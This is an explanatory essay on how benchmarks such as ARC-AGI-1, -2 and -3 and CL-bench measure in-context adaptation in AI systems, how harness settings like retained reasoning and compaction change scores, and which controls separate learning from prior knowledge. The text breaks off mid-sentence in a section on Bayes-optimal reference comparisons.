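# Measuring in-context adaptation in AI systems, and deciding which scaffolding may count

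## Background: learning during a task, and the software around a model

In-context adaptation occurs when an AI system improves at a task using information it encounters during the task, while the numbers inside its trained network stay fixed. Several tests measure this. They give a system something unfamiliar, such as a puzzle with an unstated rule or a game without instructions, and score how well it performs as it goes along. The best known are the ARC-AGI tests from the ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024.

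Every model tested this way needs software that people write to supply its input, carry out its moves, and keep or discard the record of what happened. Changing that software can change the score a great deal, which makes the scores harder to interpret than they seem.

### Weights and context

A language model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what text it produces from a given input. The developer normally freezes the weights after training, so answering questions does not change the model. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls.

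What can differ from call to call is the context, meaning everything the model receives for a given reply: instructions, examples, earlier conversation, the results of actions. Its length has a ceiling, the context window, which Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, defines as the maximum number of tokens for one call, input and output together. (Tokens are short pieces of text, each with its own number code.)

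A fixed function can still give different answers to different inputs, and in-context adaptation needs nothing more than that. Take an invented rule on short strings of letters:

- tan → natt
- pol → lopp
- rim → mirr
- sed → ?

The rule is to reverse the string and then double the last letter, so the answer is *dess*. If we replace the three pairs with tan → tanta, pol → polpo and rim → rimri and keep the last line, the right answer becomes *sedse*. A model that gets both right has used the same weights on the same question, with only the examples changed.

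Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, write the general case as a formula, which for three pairs reads:

ŷ₄ ~ LM( · | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃, y₃, x₄ )

The model computes a probability for each possible fourth output, given the three pairs and the new input, and samples its answer from those probabilities without updating its weights.

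This is in-context learning, the form of in-context adaptation in which a model infers a task from examples or text in its prompt. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) use the term more broadly, because language models also adapt to instructions, explanations and the results of their own exploration. By their criterion, a task requires some in-context learning if an ideal player with every observation so far does better on average than an ideal player who has only the current observation and knows which step it is. Repeating a word from the start of a conversation therefore counts.

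So in-context adaptation as such is easy to achieve, and a useful test has to require a demanding kind of it. In the stock example from this literature, a model given hello → bonjour and thank you → merci completes goodbye → with the French word. The model already knew French, and the two pairs only indicated that it should use that knowledge.

### Grid puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of tasks like the three-pairs exercise. Chollet published it in 2019 together with a theory of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically two to five, in which an unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker must infer the rule and construct the output for a new input. Grids run up to 30×30 cells in ten colours, and every task has its own rule. The tasks require no language or facts about the world,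 only basics such as counting, simple geometry and the idea that objects persist.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes one task in which the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole of the same shape. In another, each object's position depends on where the previous one went, so the solver can't find the last position without working out the earlier ones. Each task in the final set was solved by at least two testers from the general public, and a completed task took 2.7 minutes on average.

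Both versions are static, meaning the system receives all the evidence at once and then answers. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, a model receives the task and returns a grid without agent software around it or tools supplied by the tester, so there is little surrounding software to argue about.

### Changing the weights during the test

For a while, the best way to get a language model to solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles was test-time training, which updates the model's weights, usually temporarily, on material from the test task itself. Akyürek's group made practice puzzles from each puzzle's demonstration pairs by treating one pair as the question and the others as examples, then repeating this for every pair. They flipped, rotated and swapped colours in these to make more, up to 250 per task. They then trained a small add-on set of weights on the practice puzzles for a few steps, and the model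 used it to answer the real question. They trained a new add-on from scratch for each puzzle.

On 80 puzzles, this raised the accuracy of a model with one billion weights from 5% to 29%. Before the 5% result, the researchers had already trained the model on generated puzzles of the same general kind. The flips and colour swaps also build in human knowledge of which changes leave an ARC puzzle's rule intact. Without them, the method solved 55% fewer puzzles.

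According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report on that year's contest, test-time training produces a different variant of the model for each task. The report lists no score above 11% for language models that predicted the answer grid directly with frozen weights. But late in 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 76%, and 88% with far more computing. Chollet and colleagues put the cost per puzzle at about $200 for the lower score and $20,000 for the higher.

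In-context adaptation differs from test-time training in that no weights change. In practice, some methods of each kind are close to the boundary. *Sensi* (2026) presents a game-playing agent with frozen weights that stores what it learns in an external database, and software copies that material back into the context each turn. This is still in-context adaptation, even though the knowledge outlasts any single context window. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), from ByteDance Seed and Peking University, presents a method that lets an existing language model update some of its weights as it processes text. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found 87 papers on test-time training and describes the old split between training and use as giving way to a continuum of update speeds.

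Anyone claiming in-context adaptation therefore has to show that the model's weights did not change during the task. For a commercial model used through a provider's interface, this mostly means relying on the provider's statement that they did not.

### Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, drops the worked examples. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of turn-based games on a 64×64 grid with 16 colours. The player gets no instructions and is not told what counts as winning. Each game offers some subset of five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reflexes don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

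Suppose a player presses the first key and a square slides left. The player presses it again with the square against a wall, and nothing happens. The player has now learned two facts about the game that could only be learned by acting. The grid puzzles supplied the evidence, but here the system has to act to gather it. An inefficient search lowers the score, which compares the system's action counts with those of first-time human players.

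Each game is a series of levels. The first is a tutorial, easy enough that random play sometimes completes it, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished the whole game without having seen it before.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists transfer from one level to the next as one of the things the games require. A model with fixed weights can carry what it learned on level 1 into level 4 only through its context. If the context doesn't contain that lesson, the model must work it out again. Much therefore depends on what the software around the model puts in the context.

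### One turn of a run

Scaffolding is everything people supply around a model for a task: instructions, examples, memory handling, tools and control flow. The harness is the software that delivers it, and a model together with its harness makes up a system. Usage varies. Hugging Face wrote its glossary after one of its authors asked around at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and got differing explanations of "harness" and "scaffold". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms and reserves "evaluation harness" for software that runs and grades tests. It also makes a point that matters for scoring, which is that a test of an agent tests the model and the harness working together.

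One turn of an ARC-AGI-3 game goes roughly as follows.

1. The harness builds the context. This contains a short standing instruction (this is a game, try to win, reply with an action), whatever record of earlier turns the harness keeps, and the current frame. ARC Prize encodes each cell as a number from 0 to 15, so a full frame comes to 4,096 numbers.
2. The model replies. Many current models generate private reasoning first and a visible reply after it. The reply names an action, with coordinates if the action is a click, and may include notes.
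3. The harness extracts the action and sends it to the game. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* specifies exactly one action per structured reply, and the harness retries if such a reply is invalid.
4. The game returns the outcome. According to the interface documentation of ARC Prize, that means one or more new frames (several if something on the screen animates), the progress so far, and a status such as "not finished", "win" or "game over".
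5. The harness records the step and either starts another turn or stops. After a game over, ARC Prize accepts only a reset. It also set a limit in its original test design, ending the attempt once a level had taken five times the human number of actions.

Agents that do ordinary work use the same loop. Bolin describes it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where the model outputs a command instead of a game move. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model produces an ordinary message. Each new prompt begins with the entire old one, so in a long run the prompt will outgrow the context window unless something is removed. The people who write or configure the harness choose what to remove and what to bring back at step 1.

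Retained reasoning is a setting that keeps a model's private reasoning available to it on later turns. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when ARC Prize's harness ran GPT-5.6 Sol without this setting, the model still received its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them. It therefore had to interpret the game anew at every action. OpenAI has an obvious interest in explaining away a low score, but its account of the mechanism fits the instruction published by ARC Prize, which tells the model only that its reply will carry over to the next turn.

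Rolling truncation deletes the oldest messages once a conversation exceeds a set length, which was 175,000 characters in that harness. That limit allows at most 42 full frames, even at one character per cell. A system deep into a game can therefore lose the turns in which it learned what the keys do.

Compaction replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary so that the run can continue. In the early version that Bolin describes, a Codex user typed a command and the model wrote the summary in plain text. Codex now compacts automatically past a threshold, and the result includes an encrypted item meant to preserve the model's understanding of the conversation. This is more convenient for the agent's user than for a tester, who can preserve the model's memory but cannot read it.

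These settings can affect scores substantially. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best result was 62.7% under the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter harness, which retains reasoning and uses compaction. Astra's weights do not explain the gap. Any test of this kind therefore raises two questions. The first is whether learning within the task shows generalisation, meaning success on cases unlike those in the system's training and preparation. The second is whether the score reflects the work of the model or of the people who wrote the software around it.

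## Deciding what the score is meant to show

Whether 62.7% or 99.9% is the relevant score for GPT-6 Astra depends on what someone wants to conclude. A tester who chooses the conclusion after seeing the results will be tempted to pick one that suits them, so testers should decide what they want to claim before choosing the tasks, scoring or software.

This concern is called construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as whether a test measures what its designers intend. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks, in which more than half used a contested definition of the ability in question or no definition, and a little under half gave neither an argument nor data to show that they measured it. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) starts from the premise that evidence supports a particular claim, and that stronger claims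 need more evidence. A test that supports one conclusion can therefore be far too weak to support a stronger one.

### Four claims, one score

People use a single score from an in-context adaptation test to support at least four claims:

- Under equal conditions, this model does better than that one.
- The product works this well as its provider sells it.
- This is the most a determined user could get from the model.
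- The system is this close to human-like general learning.

Suppose a model called M scores 45% on fifty unfamiliar games, in a minimal harness that lets it carry forward only its own notes.

Comparing models requires a second score alongside M's 45%. If model N scores 30% on the same games in the same harness, M is ahead in that harness. This ranking would still hold if the harness handicapped both models equally. But M's developer may have trained it to write thorough notes, while N's developer trained N to rely on its earlier reasoning. In that case, the minimal harness lowers N's score more than M's, and N could outscore M in a different harness.

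A buyer wants to know how the product on sale performs. The 45% is about right if the provider sells M through an interface that keeps nothing between calls. But if the provider sells M with retained reasoning and compaction, the 45% comes from a configuration that no customer uses, and the buyer needs a new run.

A score of 45% is only a lower bound on what a determined user could get from M. One user who reaches 80% with a better harness would show that M can do better, but a hundred failed attempts would not prove that 45% is the limit. Safety evaluators care about the limit because someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to stop at the default settings. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to draw out a model's abilities using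 methods that match both what potential misusers could manage and how the developer expects people to use the model. Meeting both requirements will usually take more than one run.

The 45% could be too high or too low as a measure of human-like learning. It is too high if M's developer trained it on thousands of similar games, because M then had less to learn than a human newcomer. It is too low if the harness threw away thoughts that a human player would have remembered. To use the number this way, we need M's training history, human results on the same games, and some reason to think that systems that do well in these games also do well elsewhere.

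GPT-5.6 Sol is a real example of this. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, it scored 13.3% in ARC Prize's harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's, which retained its reasoning and used compaction. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for the same model on the same games in NVIDIA's agent software, where it could write and run code, keep structured memories and consult a 50-line file of guidance. The 13.3% can be compared with other models' scores in ARC Prize's harness. The 38.3% is closer to what OpenAI's customers get, and a determined user can get at least 85.1%.

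These numbers are all weak evidence about human-like learning, because developers could have studied the public games. For that reason, *ARC-AGI-3* rejects public-set scores as a measure of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree partly because they are making different claims. OpenAI recommends tests whose settings match real-world use. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that its two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions" and keeps their results separate. After OpenAI published its scores, The Decoder quoted Chollet as calling differing settings "a potential parity issue" but an acceptable one if testers report the settings and the cost.

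In its report on Astra, ARC Prize defends its Standard harness as a like-for-like comparison across providers, and adds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Comparing providers is a good reason to have a common interface, but a common interface isn't necessarily a fair test of general intelligence, because it can deny every model something that every human player has.

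### Why skill alone proves little

The claim about human-like learning needs a theory of what such learning is. Chollet (2019) supplied the theory behind the ARC tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He starts from the premise that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence in a machine, because its builders can produce that skill by writing in what they know about the task or by giving the machine enormous amounts of practice.

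We can usually infer a person's intelligence from their skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using general abilities that would also help with other tasks. A chess program may have no such abilities. Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table that stores a good response for every situation in its practice data and, in a new situation, uses the response for the nearest stored one. With unlimited practice data, the table could master any video game even though it hardly generalises.

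His real example is OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players below champion level found within days reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore grades systems by how far their success extends beyond what they have already met:

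- With no generalisation, nothing is uncertain. A program that has worked through every possible game of tic-tac-toe is an example.
- Local generalisation, or robustness, covers new cases of a familiar kind, as when a classifier sorts cat photos from dog photos it has not seen before.
- Broad generalisation, or flexibility, covers a wide category of tasks, including situations the creators could not foresee. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would qualify.
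- Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet's only examples were humans and possibly other intelligent animals.

A task can be new to a system but familiar to its developers. Suppose a programmer studies a hundred puzzles and writes rules that solve puzzles like them. Every puzzle is new to the program, but the programmer has already worked out how to solve that kind of puzzle. Chollet's developer-aware generalisation counts only success on tasks that neither the system nor its developers had met. As he points out, this treats the developer as part of the system. The same reasoning applies to whoever writes a harness. Once that person has tuned it on certain games, those games are no longer new, even if the model has never seen them.

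Chollet then defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In schematic form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

to a system's score. The full formula averages this over a chosen range of tasks, weights each task by how much we value it, and allows for chance in what the system happens to experience.

The terms other than skill are measured using the lengths of computer programs. The solution to a task is the shortest program that performs it well enough. Priors are the fraction of the solution that the system's starting state already supplies. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while learning, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the solution still missing given both the starting system and the shortest program that would have performed perfectly on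 the practice cases. If that program also handles the test cases, the difficulty is zero.

In an invented example, systems A and B both reach full skill, set at 1. A has priors of 0.1, needs experience of 0.4 and faces a difficulty of 0.5, so it scores 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. B's developers built in much more prior knowledge, so its priors are 0.5. It needs experience of 0.3 and faces a difficulty of only 0.2, because so much of the solution is already built in, so it scores 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. B's prior knowledge of the task lowers its score both by increasing the denominator and by reducing the numerator. A system that started with the whole solution would face no difficulty, so it would score zero however well it performed.

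Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, since no general method finds the shortest program for a task. The formula is useful mainly as a list of things to hold fixed or estimate. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions instead of measuring experience, and uses games designed to limit the relevant priors.

### What learning within one task could mean

Suppose M plays a game in which it must push blocks onto marked cells, using a harness that contains no hints. It does badly on the first level, then gradually improves over later levels until it is nearly as efficient as a human. At least four explanations fit this run, so the run alone does not show that M generalises. The explanations imply different results in a new kind of game, such as one in which blocks copy the player's moves three turns late.

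M may have recognised a task it already knew. Block-pushing is an old genre, and M may have used the early levels only to identify the game. Lampinen and colleagues cite experiments in which models did a task accurately even though the examples in the prompt had random answers, which suggests that the models had recovered the task from training. If M did the same, it will keep trying to push the delayed blocks, because more evidence helps only if it points to another game that M knows.

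Recognition and learning can also occur separately inside a model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) examined tasks with a fixed set of answer labels. It treats recognition as favouring those labels over unrelated words, and learning as favouring the right label over the wrong ones. The preference for the right label appeared after only a few of the network's layers, while the preference for labels over other words emerged much deeper. Recognition here is narrower than knowing a whole game, but the result shows that one correct answer can depend on both processes.

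M may instead have interpolated, combining parts of many tasks from its training. Its results on the delayed-copy game will then depend on how similar those tasks were to the game. M may do well if it practised on games with delays and on games with copying, but it should do badly if it practised on neither. Its scores should also fall across a series of games that are less and less like its training tasks.

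M may instead be using a search routine learned in training, in which it tries each key, notes what changes, avoids repeating states, and goes back when stuck. This routine works in almost any game where moves carry little penalty and have visible effects, so it can look very general. It will generally use more actions than a player who understands the game. M will also misread the delayed-copy game if the routine attributes each change to the key just pressed.

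Finally, M may have inferred a rule that was new to it. If so, after some observation it should be able to predict where the blocks will go, even for key sequences it has never tried. It should also need few actions on later levels and still cope if the colours change. M could still fail in other cases, because a rule might require an idea that it lacks.

A real run can mix all of these, and a rising score within one game is not enough to tell them apart. Doing so requires controlled changes to the context or the task.

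### Whether trained adaptability counts

A model may have learned how to infer new rules during training. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes in-context learning as the use of a learning algorithm that the model acquired in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general data. On that account, inferring a rule is not sharply distinct from running a trained routine. The paper adds that test tasks cannot be wholly unrelated to pretraining tasks.

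That limit applies to every learner. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a learner has to start with assumptions that suit its world. People got theirs from evolution and childhood. Chollet therefore does not ask tests to control for assumptions about how to learn, which he writes "are intelligence". Lampinen and colleagues reach a similar view with a simpler argument. They hold that a model has learned something if it meets a truly novel definition in its context and then uses it to answer questions correctly.

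The opposing worry is that the model may have trained on tasks like those in the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can have a model generate and solve tasks in a benchmark's style, check the solutions, train the model on the reasoning, and repeat the cycle, possibly for millions of tasks. The model then has little or no need to adapt during the test. ARC Prize also argues that today's reasoning models do well only where they have both knowledge of a field and exact feedback on their answers, while human reasoning doesn't depend on domain knowledge in this way. That contrast seems too strong, since people also reason better about things they know. The narrower point about models still holds, and Lampinen and colleagues themselves warn that models that can succeed by memorising often fail to acquire a general ability to learn in context.

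How widely an ability to learn works matters more than where it came from. A way of learning that works only in games like the training games is a skill at those games. If it works on tasks that neither the model nor its developers had met, it meets Chollet's definition of developer-aware generalisation, even though training produced it. The two cases are hard to tell apart because, as Chollet concedes, there is no sharp boundary between knowledge and ways of learning. For example, "try every key once and see what changes" is both a useful fact about games and a method of inquiry. Studying such a routine is therefore unlikely to show which case applies, so the tester has to try tasks further from the training.

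Lampinen and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "further". A task can be new in what the model must learn. It can also be new in how the material is presented, such as through instructions, worked examples or explanations. Earlier studies they cite found that even small changes to the format or order of examples affect performance. Third, the task can require the model to use what it learned flexibly. For example, a model that learns a function from examples with whole numbers might have to apply it to fractions, extend it by analogy to letters or subway stops, write code for it, or explain it. The group shows that a model can do this in simple cases.

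By these standards, ARC-AGI-3 is demanding on novelty and fairly demanding on flexible use, since later levels require combining what was learned in earlier ones. It hardly varies the presentation, because every game uses the same kind of grid and a small set of controls. A high score is therefore better evidence that a system can work out new rules by experiment than that it can learn them from a manual or a conversation.

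### Objections to intelligence as efficiency

An efficiency score measures the use of a particular resource, and choosing a different resource can reverse the verdict. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that ARC-AGI-3's action count leaves out time spent reasoning and computation outside the game, so a system may think for as long as its budget allows before each move. In the Provider Adapter harness, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline, making it about twice as efficient by that measure. At that setting, its semi-private run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. That is about 25 times what ARC Prize paid its human testers, who received about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

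In 2019, Chollet listed computation, time, energy and risk as other resources that a definition of intelligence could include, but he chose information because he thought it the most useful for research at the time. ARC Prize justifies counting actions on the grounds that both people and machines take them, and it plots scores against cost on its leaderboard. This approach is fair as long as nobody describes a system that needed less experience than people as simply "more efficient than people".

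*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, raises a more basic doubt about whether intelligence reduces to efficiency of any kind. It accepts, however, that acquiring skills efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet claims little more than that. He denies that his definition is the "one true" definition and offers it as a practical guide for research and test design. A test can rest on this modest claim, but a high score is then evidence about only one part of intelligence.

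*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) makes three criticisms of Chollet's definition. The definition does not specify which type of learning to test, such as learning from labelled answers or from free exploration. Its restriction to human-like intelligence makes it more precise only by centring it on humans. The definition also assumes that learners learn at a constant rate. Chollet acknowledges the human focus and defends it, arguing that a test needs some range of tasks and that the tasks that matter to people are the only range we know how to assess.

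The complaint that the formula assumes a constant rate of learning seems to rest on a misreading. The formula adds up the experience a learner needs to reach a set level of skill, and it works for a learning curve of any shape. But the ranking of two learners can depend on the skill threshold the tester chooses, because a slow starter that later overtakes its rival looks worse at a low threshold and better at a high one. Chollet requires comparisons to use a fixed threshold, which makes them consistent but leaves open which threshold is right.

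*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, raises the objection most relevant to ARC-AGI-3. It warns that the skill-acquisition approach can tie intelligence so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that the benchmark measures aptitude for those puzzles. This matters little when comparing two models on the same games, but it seriously weakens the claim about human-like general learning, as ARC Prize largely accepts. The foundation declined to call Astra an AGI despite its near-perfect score, on the grounds that the games have a narrow format, deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world.

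ARC Prize plans to answer with new benchmarks that test other things, such as open-ended innovation. Chollet's own 2019 guidelines suggest answering more directly, by measuring how well success on a benchmark predicts success across a range of real-world tasks.

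## Checking that the context taught the system something

A model that answers correctly after reading some examples may have learned from them, or it may have been able to answer without them. The easiest check is to ask the same questions without the examples. Other checks keep the examples but scramble their answers, use invented symbols, or draw the test questions from a different source. For very small problems, researchers can even calculate what a perfect learner would have concluded.

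### One test, run three times

Suppose model M must sort made-up words into two groups, "north" and "south", by an unstated rule. The tester asks 400 questions, of which half have the correct answer "north" and half "south", and runs the whole set three times. A short instruction always names the two labels.

| What M sees before each question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The instruction only | 41% |
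| The instruction and 20 correct examples | 81% |
| The instruction and the same 20 words, with their answers shuffled | 52% |

In the first run, M scores below the 50% expected from guessing because some of its replies contain neither label and count as wrong.

The correct examples add 40 points, but these can't all be counted as learning because the examples also show M how to reply. The shuffled examples have the same words, labels and layout, so they show this equally well. They add 11 points, which brings M to about the level of guessing. The other 29 points depend on which answer goes with which word.

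Shuffled answers can also do harm. M may find a false pattern in them and follow it, in which case the 29 points overstate what the correct examples taught. One shuffle of 20 answers may also happen to fit the rule, or to contradict it, so the tester should average over many shuffles. (Some researchers use "shuffled" for examples that keep their own answers but appear in a different order. That only tests whether order matters.)

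Even if the 29 points are sound, they would not show that M worked out a new rule, because M may have used the examples only to pick a rule it already knew. To exclude that possibility, the tester needs a rule that M is unlikely to know.

Early results raised serious doubts about whether models learn from the examples in their context. Min and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct answers in examples with random ones. Accuracy barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, across twelve models that included GPT-3. The examples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. But many of the tasks were familiar ones, such as judging sentiment, which models could partly do without examples. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, consistently reversed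 the labels. Large models tended to follow the reversed labels, while small ones kept to the usual meanings. The 2022 result therefore doesn't hold for every model, but it is a good reason to test on tasks that a model can't do from memory.

### Taking the document away

CL-bench, a benchmark from Tencent and Fudan University, applies the no-context check to long documents. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts assemble 500 contexts, including the legal system of a fictional country and the manual for a fleet of delivery drones. The experts wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on these contexts, with 31,607 yes-or-no criteria for grading the answers. A model solves a task only if its answer meets every criterion.

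GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks, the most of the ten models tested, and the average was 17.2%. *ContextGuard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks without the contexts. Nearly all of its successes therefore depended on the contexts.

The all-or-nothing grading makes both numbers harder to interpret. The average task has about 17 criteria. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion would solve only 24% of the tasks. If it had a 75% chance of meeting each one from memory, it would solve fewer than 1%. These estimates are rough because real criteria are not independent, but a model that scores 0.9% could still have a good deal of prior knowledge. Comparing the share of criteria met with and without the document would be a better control.

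A model can also depend on a document without learning a rule from it. One CL-bench criterion requires the budget of a Star Wars film as given in "Source 1". The model needs the source to answer, but it only has to find the number and copy it. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced the requirements of CL-bench tasks back to their contexts and found that 71.6% were stated there explicitly, while only 2.0% were implied by examples. CL-bench therefore mostly tests whether a model can apply stated rules, which is useful but different from testing whether it can discover rules.

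In the part of CL-bench closest to discovery, models must find laws in data or reason about a simulated environment. They averaged 11.8% on these tasks, about six points below the other categories. GPT-5.1 scored higher with experimental data (31.1%) than with observational data (16.8%).

Some of the material may not be new to the models. Dou and colleagues used invented content, altered versions of real content, and obscure or recent documents. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports a rough audit in which 55.4% of the contexts were unaltered public documents and 36.8% were fictional. A model hasn't necessarily memorised a document just because it is public, and the no-context run suggests that memory alone is rarely enough. Still, it is safer to call more than half of the contexts "obscure" than "new".

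These scores date from February 2026 and cover models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In April, *From Context to Skills* (2026) raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.1% to 25.8% with software that first turned each context into a set of written skills. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, so none of these figures is an upper limit for current models.

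### Invented symbols and shifted tests

A tester can make prior knowledge less useful by choosing tasks whose symbols have no meaning. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, De Wynter (2025) did this with nine tasks, four models and 1.89 million predictions per model. De Wynter begins by asking whether in-context learning can count as learning, given that the weights don't change.

De Wynter's answer uses a standard definition from the theory of machine learning, "probably approximately correct" learning. A learner sees labelled examples and must then label new cases so that

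Pr[ error rate ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the error rate we will accept, and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. The definition doesn't restrict where the learner stores what it has learned, so a frozen model that takes in examples and a new case and produces a label can qualify as a learner if its error stays low enough. We still need experiments to measure how well in-context learning works.

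De Wynter also requires the error to stay low when the new cases come from a different distribution than the examples. This is stricter than the textbook definition, which assumes both come from the same distribution.

The tasks included deciding whether a string of binary digits has an even number of zeros, whether the sequence *abcabb* occurs in a longer string, and whether one string is the reverse of another. Programs generated the data, some of it in arbitrary symbols. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the cases, so a model that had learned a task could score at most 95%, and a higher score would have suggested memorisation.

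The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. The prompts contained 0 to 100 examples and came in several styles. The middle column below gives the best average across the models, and the last column gives the best result from three simple learning methods, including a decision tree.

| Task | Models | Simple method |
|---|---|---|
| Find *abcabb* in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Even number of zeros | 80% | 95% |
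| Check the result of stack operations | 73% | 72% |
| Check a maze solution | 63% | not run |
| Recognise a reversed string | 61% | 72% |
| Calculate a vending machine balance | 16% | not run |

The comparison with simple methods is somewhat unfair to the language models, because the simple methods could train on 2,000 cases. But the differences between tasks are harder to dismiss. A machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory can do both the *abcabb* task and the maze task, yet the models' scores on the two differ by 31 points. De Wynter concludes that success on one task is a poor guide to success on a formally similar one. Formal similarity may be the wrong measure, since the maze task also requires interpreting a map. Either way, a tester can't assume that a result on one task will hold for another.

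Several of the controls show what the models took from the prompt:

- Accuracy kept rising with more examples and was usually highest at 50 to 100, far more than the handful that people often associate with in-context learning.
- When de Wynter replaced the instruction with random words, accuracy started low but came close to the normal results as the number of examples grew. The models must have obtained the task from the examples here, because the instruction contained nothing useful.
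- Changing the order of the examples made little difference.
- GPT-4o did as well or better on average when all its examples had the negative label, although its results varied more. Such examples can't show what separates the two classes, so part of its accuracy must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the instruction.

De Wynter also tried random labels, but only on GPT-4o, and used them in both the examples and the test cases. With random test labels there is no right answer to learn, so this run gives a floor for comparison and does not repeat the experiment by Min and colleagues.

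De Wynter tested the effect of a shift in the data with five test sets that differed increasingly from the examples in the prompt, for instance in the probabilities used to generate strings or the size of the mazes. Accuracy fell as the difference grew, and it fell more than three times as steeply when the prompt had the model reason step by step as when it contained only examples, though the size of the effect varied widely between tasks. Step-by-step prompts were the most sensitive to the shift, even though they gave the best scores on four of the nine tasks.

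De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, "albeit not a robust one". That seems fair for the models in the study, but they date from 2023 and 2024, and none reasons at length before answering. De Wynter expects reasoning models to do better but still have trouble with shifted tests.

### Comparing a model with an ideal learner

An accuracy of 62% may be poor or excellent, depending on how much the examples reveal. If the examples fit three rules equally well, no learner can reliably do better than guess among them. To tell how much a model missed, a tester has to work out what a perfect learner would have concluded from the same examples.

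Such a learner uses Bayesian inference. It starts with a probability for every possible rule (the prior), discards or downgrades rules that don't fit the examples, and averages the predictions of the rest. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) explains that this is a natural yardstick for language models because training with unlimited data and computing would produce exactly this learner, with a prior that matched the training data. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) calls the distance between a trained model and this ideal the "Bayes gap".

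For years, researchers could apply the yardstick only to small networks they had trained themselves, because they knew the prior for those networks. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained networks on number pairs from several families of functions. The networks identified the right family from examples almost as well as possible when their training had covered it well, but failed in various ways on functions outside the training mixture. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that two ideal predictors explained most of its networks' behaviour. One treats any new task as one of the training tasks, and the other allows for any task of the same general kind. A network can therefore perform close to the ideal just by recognising tasks from its training.

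Nobody outside the developers knows the training data of a commercial model, and even the developers could not calculate its ideal predictions. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, avoid the problem by choosing a prior themselves. Their benchmark, F-ICL, uses a tiny programming language with five instructions that move along a row of bits, flip them and repeat steps. They listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and gave shorter programs more weight. The ideal probability of an output *s* for a new input is then

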